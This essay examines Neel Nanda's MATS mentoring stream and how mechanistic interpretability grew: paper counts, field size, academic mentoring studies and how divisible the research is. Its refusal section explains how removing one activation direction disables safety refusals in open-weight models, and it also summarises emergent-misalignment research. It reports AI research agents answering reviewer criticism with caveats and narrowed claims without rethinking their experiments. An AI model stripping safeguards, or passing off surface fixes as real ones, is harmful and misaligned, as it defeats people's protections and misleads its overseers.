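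The agents were able to do the engineering. They debugged their rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, even though nine of the 11 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Stopping early saves time only if the test can tell a bad idea from a good one. The personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but it got some encouraging results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents also gave up their most ambitious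 ideas within ten hours, after small tests that couldn't have shown whether those ideas were good.

Nanda says he helps with choosing a direction, designing a fair test and deciding when to stop, so the result fits his description of the job. But the agents did get criticism, because they had to submit drafts to automated reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to rethink the experiments. They treated fatal and minor problems as about equally important, and finished with more than half of their language model credit unspent.

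Criticism is not enough if the person receiving it can't tell which parts matter. A human mentor can point those parts out, but has only 90 minutes and won't be there when the next problem comes up. Scholars do some of the thinking as well as the execution, so they need a fair amount of judgement of their own to make use of the meeting. A sprint is a reasonable way to find people who have it.

Kirgis and colleagues didn't test what the agents could do with a mentor. People fixed a software fault, gave the agents an extra day and asked them to make their papers easier to read, but nobody told the personas agent to go back to the two methods it had skipped. Repeating the experiment with one 90-minute mentor meeting in the middle would test Nanda's routine more directly. If the agents then produced good papers, it would mean they had lacked a small amount of expert judgement.

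The evidence is also limited to two questions. The reviewers had spent months on their own answers and knew that an AI system had written the papers, both of which could have made them harsher. However, a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

For now, agents probably make a mentor's judgement more valuable, because a pair that uses them can bring far more results to each meeting, while the mentor still has only 90 minutes to decide which to believe.

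### Group size in other sciences

*Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022) compared the careers of scientists trained in large and small university research groups. The study combined a crowd-sourced family tree of academic supervision with a database of publications, covering 309,654 scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience. The main comparison included only people who had graduated by 1995, so that the researchers could follow each career for 25 years.

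The study measured the size of a person's group by counting everyone their mentor had trained in the five years before and after that person's graduation. For each graduation year, it compared people from the largest quarter of groups with people from the smallest quarter. Someone "survived" in academia if they later supervised at least one mentee.

In the 1990s, the survival rate was 30% to 40% lower for people from big groups. In physics in 1990, 61% of people from small groups survived, compared with 33% of those from big ones, according to Physics World's *Early career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave*. But the survivors from big groups trained more people than those from small groups, and their papers got more citations per year. Anyone who looked only at successful former mentees would wrongly conclude that big groups were better for everybody.

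The published version, *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* by Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025), reached the same conclusion with more data. According to Slashdot's *Study reveals lab size impacts PhD students' academic careers*, the study covered 1.5 million scientists and found that survival rates were 38% to 48% lower for big groups between the 1980s and 1995.

A possible explanation is that busy mentors have less time for each person. In the preprint, people from big groups who survived had written more papers with their mentor during training than those who dropped out, while small groups showed no noticeable difference. Xing and colleagues take this as a sign that a mentor's attention protects people in big groups from dropping out. But mentors may also write more papers with students who already look likely to succeed. The survival gap remained when the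 researchers compared people with similar early publication records and similar mentors, but such records can't capture everything a mentor notices about a student.

A large group can also have more than one mentor. NERDS, a Copenhagen research group, describes itself as fairly big but with several mentors who aren't too busy. MATS also spreads the work of supervision by giving scholars a research manager.

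Mathematics shows a related pattern. *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) used the supervision records of 114,666 mathematicians, going back to 1637. It found that people whose mentors trained few students went on to train 37% more students than expected. The number of students someone trains doesn't directly measure the quality of their mathematics, but it matters to a young field that is short of mentors.

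*Research groups* (Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker, 2015) examined the output of groups run by 398 life scientists in the United Kingdom, rather than what became of the groups' members. Larger groups published more, but doubling a group's size less than doubled its output, and size was only very weakly related to citations. Cook and colleagues concluded that funders would get more from additional leaders with small groups, unless a postdoctoral researcher or doctoral student cost less than a fifth as much as a leader.

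That result may not hold generally. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* reviewed 51 papers on the question and found no consistent answer. Of the 12 that looked at research teams and gave a single overall result, three found diminishing returns, three found increasing returns, and three found that output grew in proportion to size. Two found that medium-sized teams did best, and one was unclear.

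### What carries over to a three-month programme

Nanda has had about 60 mentees in a few years, which makes his group enormous by the measure Xing and colleagues used. But he rarely has more than ten in a research phase, and they spend only a few months with him. A doctoral student may depend on one supervisor for years and lose a great deal by leaving. A MATS scholar who finds after three months that research isn't for them has lost much less, and may be right to leave. The survival figures therefore can't predict how many of Nanda's scholars will stay in the field. Interpretability is also too young for anyone to have followed its researchers for 25 years.

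The evidence about attention seems more likely to apply, because people can compete for a mentor's time in a three-month programme just as they can in a longer one. Nanda meets every pair weekly and supervises a paper by each pair, so nobody in the research phase should get as little attention as the neglected members of a big laboratory. The training phase is much closer to the big groups in the data, because more than 30 people share one mentor and most of them leave after five weeks. Judging his methods by the scholars who reached the research phase is a similar mistake to counting only the survivors from big groups.

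The advice to fund more leaders with smaller groups only works if there are more leaders to fund. When interpretability had very few, an eighth scholar in Nanda's stream could be worth taking even if they added less than the first. By 2026, when MATS planned for almost as many mentors as scholars, the eighth scholar might have done better as the first scholar in another mentor's stream.

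## What the scholars produced and how much of the growth it accounts for

In August 2025, Nanda wrote that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. He also counted 15 papers at top conferences, but didn't say how many of them were among the 30. Seven of his former scholars were doing interpretability research at the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, and two led research teams at the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests such systems. His 2026 total on the MATS page is about 60 people, but MATS mentions about 50 alumni further down. The other ten may be current scholars, or one of the numbers may be out of date.

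These totals are Nanda's own, but they are consistent with each other. Fifty scholars in pairs make 25 teams, so 30 papers would mean that a few teams wrote a second one during their extension. If a different pair led each of the 15 conference papers, 30 of the 50 scholars would have one. This agrees with his statement that the typical scholar publishes at least one paper at a top conference as joint first author.

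Scholars in Nanda's stream also wrote a large share of the programme's papers. MATS reported 446 scholars and more than 150 papers over four years when it invited applications for the summer of 2026. Nanda's 50 scholars made up about 11% of the total and produced 30 papers, about 20% of the output. Part of the difference is probably because scholars who work on policy have less reason to write conference papers. Timing also contributes, since the newest of the 446 had hardly begun to publish.

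The 150 papers have more than 7,400 citations, or about 49 each. Their h-index is 37, meaning that 37 papers have at least 37 citations each and the rest have no more than 37. About three-quarters of the papers are therefore below the average, which depends heavily on the most cited ones.

### Refusal and emergent misalignment

Two of the stream's best-known papers use a method close to the happiness vector, the exercise that Nanda sets beginners. Andy Arditi, a scholar in the winter of 2023–24, wrote *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) with six co-authors, including Nanda. They wanted to know how chat models refuse harmful requests. They subtracted each model's mean activation on harmless requests from its mean on harmful ones. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction r̂. They then removed that direction from the residual stream h:

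h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

The product h · r̂ measures how far h points along r̂. For example, if h is (2, 1) and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8), the product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The researcher then subtracts 2r̂, or (1.2, 1.6), from h, leaving (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂.

Removing this direction made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Both effects held in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The method is also a safety risk, because anyone with a model's weights can use it to disable refusals with little damage to the model's other abilities.

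Anna Soligo and Edward Turner, scholars in the summer of 2025, studied emergent misalignment with Nanda and one of his DeepMind colleagues. For *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on narrowly harmful data, which made it behave badly in general. The training made only nine very small additions to the model's weights, so they could study each one separately. They also extracted a "misalignment direction" from one such model. Removing that direction also sharply reduced bad behaviour in other models, including ones trained on different harmful data, so different kinds of bad training had apparently made a similar change inside the models.

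A beginner can learn to subtract two averages in an afternoon. These papers became influential because the scholars chose behaviours that matter for safety and tested a simple explanation on many models. Nanda thinks a mentor helps most with choosing and testing, so one would expect papers like these if his account of supervision is right, but also if very able people were working on accessible problems.

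### Alumni as mentors and organisers

Arthur Conmy now leads DeepMind's applied interpretability team and has mentored MATS scholars of his own. He was already an accomplished researcher when he joined Nanda's stream, so Nanda did more to recruit and help a future mentor than to create one. Bilal Chughtai, who had much less of a record when he started, went on to Apollo Research. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review, lists him and his colleague Lee Sharkey as its first two authors.

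Other scholars helped run the field's workshops. NeurIPS (2025) lists Arditi, Soligo and Nanda among the organisers of that year's mechanistic interpretability workshop, and Arditi was a programme chair of the next one. MATS reports that a scholar from the wider programme in summer 2024 co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools.

Former scholars who mentor can make a field grow without any further effort from the original mentor. Suppose that each mentor trains *m* people and a share *q* of them become mentors who train just as many. Each generation is then

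*q* × *m*

times as large as the one before. A mentor who trains 50 people needs only one successor like himself to keep the numbers level, and two to double them. A mentor who trains six needs one in six to follow. Large streams therefore spread faster even if very few of their members go on to teach. But the successors must also run large streams, and hardly anyone besides Nanda has mentored 50 people. If Conmy and others take two or three scholars at a time, as most MATS mentors do, the second generation will grow much more slowly than the first.

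Nine of Nanda's 50 scholars held the laboratory or government posts he mentions. That is an impressive proportion for people who were mostly new to the field, but without a comparison group nobody can say how many of the nine would have reached similar posts anyway.

### How large the field became

Nanda told The Inside View in 2023 that the field had grown from about five people to "30 to 50". Two years later, his interviewer at 80,000 Hours spoke of hundreds of researchers. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a personal guide to the field, estimates that there were more than 500 in February 2026. This is the newest estimate, but it is best treated as a guess.

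Other figures suggest that it is at least the right order of magnitude. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, the proposal for the event that followed the NeurIPS 2025 workshop, reports that the 2025 workshop attracted over 600 people. Many of them were presumably just curious, and plenty of researchers did not attend. A September 2025 tally of AI safety organisations lists ten that specialise in interpretability, with the equivalent of 122 full-time staff. It puts DeepMind in another category and leaves out most university groups, so the total must be considerably higher. Six of the ten organisations were founded in 2024.

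The workshop's submissions are the best documented measure.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (informal estimates) | 30–50 in 2023 | 500 in 2026 | 10 to 17 times |
| Workshop submissions | 143 in 2024 | 801 in 2026 | 5.6 times |
| Papers in the Scopus database that use the term | 3 in 2022 | 23 in 2024 | 7.7 times |

Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), the three programme chairs of the 2026 workshop, warn against reading too much into their own numbers. Their paper, *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, reports that submissions rose from 143 to 320 and then, seven months later, to 801. The share with a single author rose from 9% to 24%, or from about 13 papers to about 190. Solo papers account for a little over a quarter of the growth. Submissions with two or more authors still rose from about 130 to about 610,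 a 4.7-fold increase.

People also submitted more papers each. In 2024, 6% of submissions came from someone who was first author of more than one. By 2026 the share was 19%, and one person was first author of six. Arditi and colleagues ran every paper through a program that detects AI-written text, and found more of it in solo papers and in those from repeat first authors. The program measures only writing style, so its results don't show whether a person did the research. But they suggest that part of the latest jump came from people using AI to produce more papers, which would inflate any estimate of the number of researchers.

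A submission isn't always new research either. The call for papers in *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) welcomed papers that the main conference had already accepted or that were under review at NeurIPS.

Counting published papers avoids some of these problems, but the total depends on which work is considered mechanistic. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 papers about explaining AI systems from the 2023 and 2024 meetings of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. The model classified 19% of them, about 117, as mechanistic interpretability and 31% as concept-based explanations, a category that included sparse autoencoders. The categories overlap, so counting both gives between 191 and 308 papers. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, but that sample is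 too small to establish how accurate the totals are.

Searching for the exact phrase gives far lower numbers. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found only 32 papers for those two years in Scopus, a large index of academic literature. The absolute numbers are therefore almost meaningless unless we define which papers count, though both the Scopus count and the workshop's submissions rose steeply.

Some of that rise comes from the growth of AI research as a whole. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers 80,814 papers from five conferences, the same three plus one on language and one on computer vision. The number of papers on mechanistic interpretability grew 3.7 times, to 100 in 2025. The total number of accepted papers at these conferences grew 2.3 times, from 8,733 in 2022 to 19,800 in 2025. Mechanistic interpretability grew faster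 than the conferences as a whole but still made up only about 0.5% of their papers in 2025.

### The share that came through MATS

If *M* is the number of people who have been through MATS, *f* the share who worked on interpretability, *r* the share of those still in the field and *H* the size of the field, then MATS alumni make up

(*M* × *f* × *r*) / *H*

of its researchers. MATS has now trained more than 500 people. Interpretability's 37% share of scholars' talks in the winter of 2023–24 is a reasonable upper limit for *f*. MATS reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. That is an upper limit for *r*, because some of them will have changed subject. Everything else here is a guess.

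| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trained by MATS | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Share who worked on interpretability | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Share of those still in the field | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Interpretability researchers from MATS | 50 | 98 | 148 |
| Size of the field | 800 | 500 | 300 |
| Share of the field from MATS | 6% | 20% | 49% |

The range is very wide, mostly because nobody has properly counted the field's researchers. A sensible central estimate is 20%. Including other programmes, such as Anthropic's fellowship and the ARENA course, would raise the figure, but we can't just add their numbers because many people attend more than one programme. If these programmes had brought in half as many researchers as MATS, with no overlap, the central estimate would be about 30%.

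The author list of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* provides a separate check. Ten of its 29 authors worked at MATS, Decode Research, or one of three organisations that MATS says its alumni co-founded (Apollo Research, Timaeus and Leap Labs). Adding Conmy makes 11, or 38%. Apollo is overrepresented because it organised the review and supplied six authors. Without those six, the share is 5 of 23, or 22%. People who work at a company co-founded by a MATS alumnus haven't necessarily been through MATS themselves, but the programme at least helped to create their jobs.

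Nanda's scholars make up at most 12% of a field of 500, even if all 60 stayed. His mentoring mattered much more in 2023, when he was supervising nine people at once in a field he estimated at 30 to 50. Those nine may have been 18% to 30% of the field, though he didn't say whether his estimate included them. A mentor who trains a large part of a tiny field also influences who can teach the next arrivals, so his early scholars matter more to the field's growth than his later ones.

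The same approach gives a rough figure for papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues found about 117 at three conferences in 2023 and 2024, and Khanbayov and Kurban found 100 at five conferences in 2025. The total is about 217, although the two teams used different definitions. Nanda's 15 conference papers would be about 7% of it. If 30% of MATS's 150 papers were on interpretability and half of those reached a top conference, the programme as a whole would account for about 23 papers, or 10%. Nanda's stream would then have written most of the programme's interpretability papers at these conferences.

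MATS can't have caused most of the latest jump in workshop submissions. The 2026 workshop received 481 more submissions than the previous one. If a MATS round had included 120 scholars, the number planned for that summer, and each had submitted a paper, they would have supplied only about a quarter of the increase.

### Laboratories and universities

Nanda was about the fourth member of Olah's team at Anthropic, which had at least 25 people by 2025. If the field has 500 people, that is only 5% of it, but Anthropic also affected the field's growth in ways that a headcount doesn't measure. By mid-2024, Anthropic researchers and others were applying SAEs to models with billions of parameters. Some apparent effects of Nanda's mentoring also began with the ideas and software of Olah's team, including the tool behind TransformerLens.

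Universities supplied many more people. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), has 27 authors, 19 of whom belong to a university or public research institute. The 2025 review has 29 authors, nine of whom do. Two people worked on both papers: Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. In 2023, two teams of this size with so little overlap would have needed almost everyone in the field.

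Academics were studying the insides of neural networks long before anyone called it mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues trace the work to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks could learn representations spread over many units. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman tracked how the internal state of a small network changed as it read a sentence word by word. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers in language processing published many studies using probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. SAEs also build on decades of research into sparse coding, which describes data as a combination of a few components.

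In slides for a talk, Wiegreffe (2024) dated the start of this wave in language processing and computer vision to between 2015 and 2017. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, first met in November 2018, nearly six years before the first mechanistic interpretability workshop.

Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe argued in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that people use the term "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways. The narrow technical definition covers only research that establishes cause and effect inside a model, as activation patching tries to do. The broad technical definition covers any study of a model's internals. The narrow cultural definition covers research by the community that grew up around Olah and AI safety, and the broad cultural definition covers nearly all interpretability research. A researcher who trained probes in 2019 was part of the field only under the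 two broad definitions.

As broader meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" spread, people joined the field without changing their work. Two critics of the label now work under it. Saphra is an author of the 2026 survey, and Wiegreffe helped organise the 2025 workshop. Barez and colleagues also describe scattered communities coming together under the term.

Nobody has measured how many people were relabelled in this way. If they made up a fifth of the 500, and the field began with about 40 people, the number of real newcomers since 2023 would be about 360 instead of 460. MATS's 98 researchers would then make up about 27% of those newcomers, compared with 20% of the whole field. Counting relabelled researchers as newcomers therefore overstates the field's growth and understates the contribution of training programmes.

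### Open models, money and publicity

An openly available model can start a wave of research by itself, as one did before MATS began. In 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that anyone could download. So many people studied its internals that the work became known as BERTology, and by 2020 there was enough of it for a review. These language researchers did not have Nanda's lists or a programme that matched beginners with mentors, though many had doctoral supervisors. Open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama and Gemma, also contributed to the growth of the 2020s, and people could have studied them regardless of what mentors did.

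ChatGPT then drew far more people to language models. Khanbayov and Kurban counted fewer than 340 papers a year with a language-model keyword until 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. The number of papers about language models nearly quadrupled in two years, so more research on how they work was to be expected.

Khanbayov and Kurban also found that other topics had grown just as abruptly. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, grew about 16-fold, from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. AI safety training programmes had nothing to do with that growth. A research topic can evidently grow this quickly when a method starts to work and the models are available, so the speed of interpretability's growth is weak evidence for any theory about its mentors.

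Interpretability stands out because its early researchers had little commercial reason to join. Investors arrived late. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, was founded in 2024, raised $50 million in April 2025 and was valued at $1.25 billion by February 2026. The same source puts total spending on interpretability at $50–100 million a year. This money can help explain why the field kept growing after 2024, but not its growth from five people to 50, when its main support came from AI companies, universities and the donors behind programmes such as MATS.

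Publicity started earlier. Nanda announced his results on modular addition in his first tweet, which he told The Inside View was still his most popular. He also appeared on podcasts and published recordings of his walkthroughs. This publicity recruits people he never supervises, so its effect on the field's growth is hard to separate from that of his mentoring. The laboratories have a much larger audience than he does. By 2026, the field had appeared on *MIT Technology Review*'s annual list of breakthrough technologies, which probably brought in newcomers who had never heard of MATS.

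The other causes therefore mattered most after about 2023. Before then, the field was small enough for a few mentors to train a substantial part of it, and investors and most language researchers had not yet taken an interest. Afterwards, MATS and similar programmes seem to have supplied a large minority of the new researchers, while ChatGPT, open models, universities and money brought in the rest.

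### More papers and the progress they represent

The dispute over how small networks combine permutations produced at least three papers. All three count toward the field's output, and together they improved the explanation, but they were not three times as much progress as a single correct paper would have been.

Moshkovitz and colleagues think the problem is general. Of the 617 papers they analysed, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and another 11% included a study with users. They argue that deep learning researchers could develop methods without much theory because better methods made measurably better predictions. Research on explanations has no such measure, so researchers can keep publishing new methods without knowing whether the methods are improving. Their criticism is mainly of tools meant to help users and developers,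 and they exempt research that tries to understand how networks work. Many of the scholars' papers are exempt for this reason, but others, such as those that train and compare SAEs, are closer to the tools being criticised.

Acceptance through peer review also becomes a less reliable sign that an expert has checked a paper as more reviewers leave the work to AI. In 2026, the detector flagged at least one passage as AI-written in half of the workshop's reviews, and it flagged the whole text of 17%. Arditi and colleagues found 24 largely AI-written papers that had both a review they could confidently attribute to AI and one they could attribute to a person. On average, the score in the AI-written review was 1.38 points higher.

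The best papers had changed less. Arditi and colleagues found that in more than 90% of the papers chosen as spotlights, the detector flagged less than a quarter of the text. The venue had room for roughly 200 posters, so the chairs chose online display for the other papers that met their standard. People who know the subject well enough to judge a paper are now scarce, as mentors are, because both jobs take years of experience. A programme that turns 50 beginners into competent reviewers helps with that shortage, although none of the usual counts includes this benefit.

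## How far interpretability research can be divided

Mechanistic interpretability could take in hundreds of newcomers only because it had hundreds of separate projects for them. Perhaps that mattered more than who supervised them, and any competent mentor could have handed out the work. A research agenda is decomposable to the extent that different people can finish parts of it independently and their results can be combined to help answer its main question. An agenda can meet one condition without the other. For example, thirty people might each finish a project independently without bringing the main question any closer to an answer.

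### Serial and parallel work

Fred Brooks managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s and concluded that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he explained that workers and months are interchangeable only if people can divide a task without having to talk to each other. Picking cotton meets this condition. Pregnancy takes nine months, and a second mother doesn't shorten it. Software falls in between, because programmers who write different parts have to make them fit together. If everyone in a group of *n* must coordinate with everyone else, the number of pairs who have to agree is

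*n*(*n* − 1) / 2,

or 435 for 30 people. When 30 trainees split into separate teams of two, as they do in Nanda's research sprint, there are only 15.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drew a similar distinction for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), he imagined that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four serial chains of work that take 25 years each, however many people join, so the whole job takes at least 25 years. Soares concluded that the bottleneck is time for serial work, not the number of researchers.

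He thinks research is easiest to do in parallel when it stays close to observing present-day systems, and most serial when it needs new theory or concepts. He could imagine a large number of people with good transparency tools studying a single AI's mind, so much of interpretability could be done in parallel. But one reader replied that parts of interpretability are serial too, such as first working out how to interpret a transformer. Another argued, about alignment in general, that once someone has invented a framework, many engineers can build on it at the same time. Interpretability's history looks similar. A few people on Olah's team worked out how to describe a transformer's circuits, and hundreds of others then applied the description.

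### What 30 people can speed up

Computer scientists use a formula named after Gene Amdahl to calculate how much faster a job runs on several processors. Let one processor take time 1, and let *p* be the divisible share of the job. The rest takes 1 − *p* however many processors there are, while *n* processors finish the divisible share in *p*/*n*. The speed-up is

S(*n*) = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

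Applied to people, this gives a rough idea of what a mentor gains from a large group. If a project would take one person 30 months and 90% of it is divisible, 30 people need 3 months for the serial part and 0.9 months for the rest, so they finish about 7.7 times as fast. If only half is divisible, they need 15.5 months and finish about 1.9 times as fast.

| Divisible share | 8 people | 30 people | 500 people | Upper limit |
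|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 99% | 7.5 | 23.3 | 83.5 | 100 |

On a half-divisible problem, a field of 500 people is hardly faster than one stream of eight.

Unlike a programmer, who knows a program's steps beforehand, researchers often learn the next step from the result of the last one, so nobody can measure *p* for interpretability in advance. The formula also leaves out the coordination that worried Brooks, and it assumes that nothing else happens during the serial part. In Soares's example, 90% of the work is parallel, so the formula gives a maximum speed-up of 10. But his four long chains can run side by side, which raises the maximum to 1,000 / 25 = 40.

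Several people can also attempt the same hard problem. If each has a 5% chance of solving it, 30 independent attempts give a 79% chance that at least one succeeds. People who learned from the same mentor and use the same library will tend to fail in the same way, so the group's chance is lower than 79%.

The biggest difference is that Amdahl's formula describes finishing a fixed job sooner, whereas a growing field takes on more jobs. John Gustafson, another computer scientist, suggested in 1988 measuring how much more work the processors do in the same time. If 30 people spend a tenth of their time on steps that only one person can usefully do, and the rest on separate projects, they get through

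0.1 + 0.9 × 30 = 27.1

times as much work as one person. This is closer to how a field grows. A field can keep hiring as long as it has separate projects to offer, whether or not they bring its main goal any nearer. Interpretability could therefore have grown very fast even if its central problem is mostly serial.

### Where interpretability divides easily

Interpretability meets most of the conditions that make research easy to share out, but there are exceptions to all of them.

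| Condition | Evidence for it | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Small models are enough | Induction heads appear in two-layer models and in very large ones | Other findings may not carry over |
| Weights are public | Anyone can download GPT-2, Llama or Gemma | Outsiders can't look inside most of the best models |
| Experiments take minutes | Patching every head in GPT-2 Small takes 144 short runs | Training a new kind of model takes much longer |
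| People can check their own results | Changing an activation should have the predicted effect | Three teams worked on how small networks combine permutations, and about half the networks remain unexplained |
| Projects rarely wait for each other | Only 24 of the 339 rows in Nanda's problem list build on another row | Many projects depend on the same few methods |

These exceptions don't stop newcomers from starting projects, but they can make the finished work less useful. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay, Nanda and his team at DeepMind list the settings they consider useful under many different assumptions about how AI will develop. They leave out toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, which beginners can work on at home, because it is too easy to end up studying quirks that don't generalise. They still expect some great projects on such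 models, but want a stronger argument for each one.

Projects listed as separate problems can still depend on the same method. Dozens of people can use that method without waiting for one another, but if it turns out to be flawed, all their projects lose value at once.

### How tools make problems divisible

Nanda considers interpretability an unusually easy field to learn alone, because it has plenty of teaching materials, needs little computing power and gives quick feedback. He produced some of those materials himself, so the field is easy to divide partly because of a mentor's work.

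The sociologist Joan Fujimura described the same process in cancer research. In a 1987 paper, she argued that researchers make a scientific problem "do-able" by aligning three levels of work: the experiment, the laboratory with its staff and equipment, and the wider world of funders and colleagues. A clever experiment isn't do-able if the laboratory lacks the equipment or nobody will pay for it. Whether a problem is do-able therefore depends partly on how people have organised the work.

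Fujimura (1988) then studied how research on oncogenes, genes that can turn a normal cell cancerous, spread to many laboratories. She attributed much of this spread to a standard package, which combined the theory that oncogenes cause cancer with recombinant DNA technologies, the methods for cutting and joining DNA. Laboratories with quite different specialities could take questions from the theory and use the technologies to answer them, without having to invent either. According to the publisher's description of *Crafting Science*, Fujimura's later book on the subject, scientists built theories and technologies together and kept adjusting them to each other.

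Interpretability acquired a similar package between 2021 and 2023. Olah's team supplied the theory that networks contain circuits a person can follow, TransformerLens and activation patching supplied the technique, and Nanda's list supplied the questions. GPT-2's weights had been public since 2019, but few people outside the AI companies looked for circuits in it before the package existed. This doesn't prove that the package drew people into the field, because ChatGPT came out in the same year as TransformerLens and also drew people in.

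*Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the more general term "parallelization technology" for anything that lets people divide, coordinate and combine their work. In one of its examples, engineers who want to improve a robot factory's production line have to propose, make and test each change, usually several times. Hiring more engineers doesn't remove the wait for tests. An accurate simulator would let them test many changes at once, and good tools like this raise *p* in Amdahl's terms.

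The two explanations of the field's growth, mentoring and the divisibility of its problems, therefore overlap. A mentor who publishes software and a list of questions makes the problems easier for everybody to divide. But such tools only help if the subject can be divided at all, and the earlier wave of research on BERT suggests that it was fairly divisible to begin with. Some problems, such as the search for a theory of a network's parts, can't be split with any current tool.

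### Whether people choose the problems that matter

Fujimura called the rush into oncogene research a bandwagon. A package that makes certain problems do-able draws people toward them, whether or not those problems are the most important. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, criticized his whole field for this in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He compared most of its researchers to a drunk who dropped his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

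Wentworth explains the pattern with two invented newcomers, who might both have entered through MATS. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when something has tampered with the evidence people can see. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He soon has some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work matters.

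Differences in difficulty can strongly affect which problems a field works on. Suppose 100 newcomers start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one, and those with nothing to show after three months leave. If 5% have results on the hard problem and 60% on the easy one, 65 people remain, and 60 of them (92%) are working on the easy problem. This could happen even if every newcomer had chosen a problem at random. Nanda's sprints have the same effect sooner, because participants are asked for signs of progress after a week or two.

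Wentworth adds that when people can't see how to approach a hard problem, they turn away within seconds and later find a reason to work on something easier. He thinks recruiters have brought in too many ordinary science undergraduates, and that progress on the core problems takes roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. He has tried to train people to that level and found no substitute for years of study. If he is right, a three-month programme can't produce the researchers who are needed most, however well its mentors teach.

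Wentworth's selection model is convincing, but it doesn't show that the easy problems are the wrong ones. He acknowledges this and assumes they are unimportant, linking to arguments elsewhere. In a critical review below the essay, a reader objects that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible, because people should prefer problems they can make progress on. The reviewer also disputes his description of MATS scholars' technical background. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that most work in any field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway.

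Wentworth was much less critical of interpretability when Gao raised it. He agreed that most of it is poor but thought the pressures on its researchers were not too bad. He wrote that the field might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems of alignment if it had about ten times as much time as seemed to be available. His doubt is more about whether interpretability researchers can finish in time than about whether they chose the right problems, so Soares's point about serial years applies here too.

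### The wave of work on sparse autoencoders

In 2023, Anthropic showed that an SAE could extract interpretable features from a small language model. Over the following year or so, many researchers tried to build better ones. For an activation vector *x* and the SAE's list of features *f*, a common form of training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁,

where *x̂* is the rebuilt vector. The first term is the error in rebuilding, the second is the total size of the features, and λ sets how strongly training favours a short list. Fewer active features usually mean a larger error, so researchers compared designs by how well they rebuilt the activations at a given level of sparsity.

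They often measured this by putting the rebuilt activations back into the language model and checking how well it still predicted text. In an invented example, the model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the rebuilt activations and 10.0 with the activations set to zero. The SAE has then recovered

(10.0 − 3.2) / (10.0 − 3.0) = 97%

of the loss. Such a measure makes research very easy to divide. Anyone could change the design, train it on an open-weight model and add another point to the same graph.

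But nobody knew how useful an SAE with a 97% score was. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda's team, says that a perfect score would be wonderful but looks unrealistic, and that a somewhat smaller error doesn't show what people can now do with the SAE. Nanda said in a talk that month that he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024, when his team was working toward such scores.

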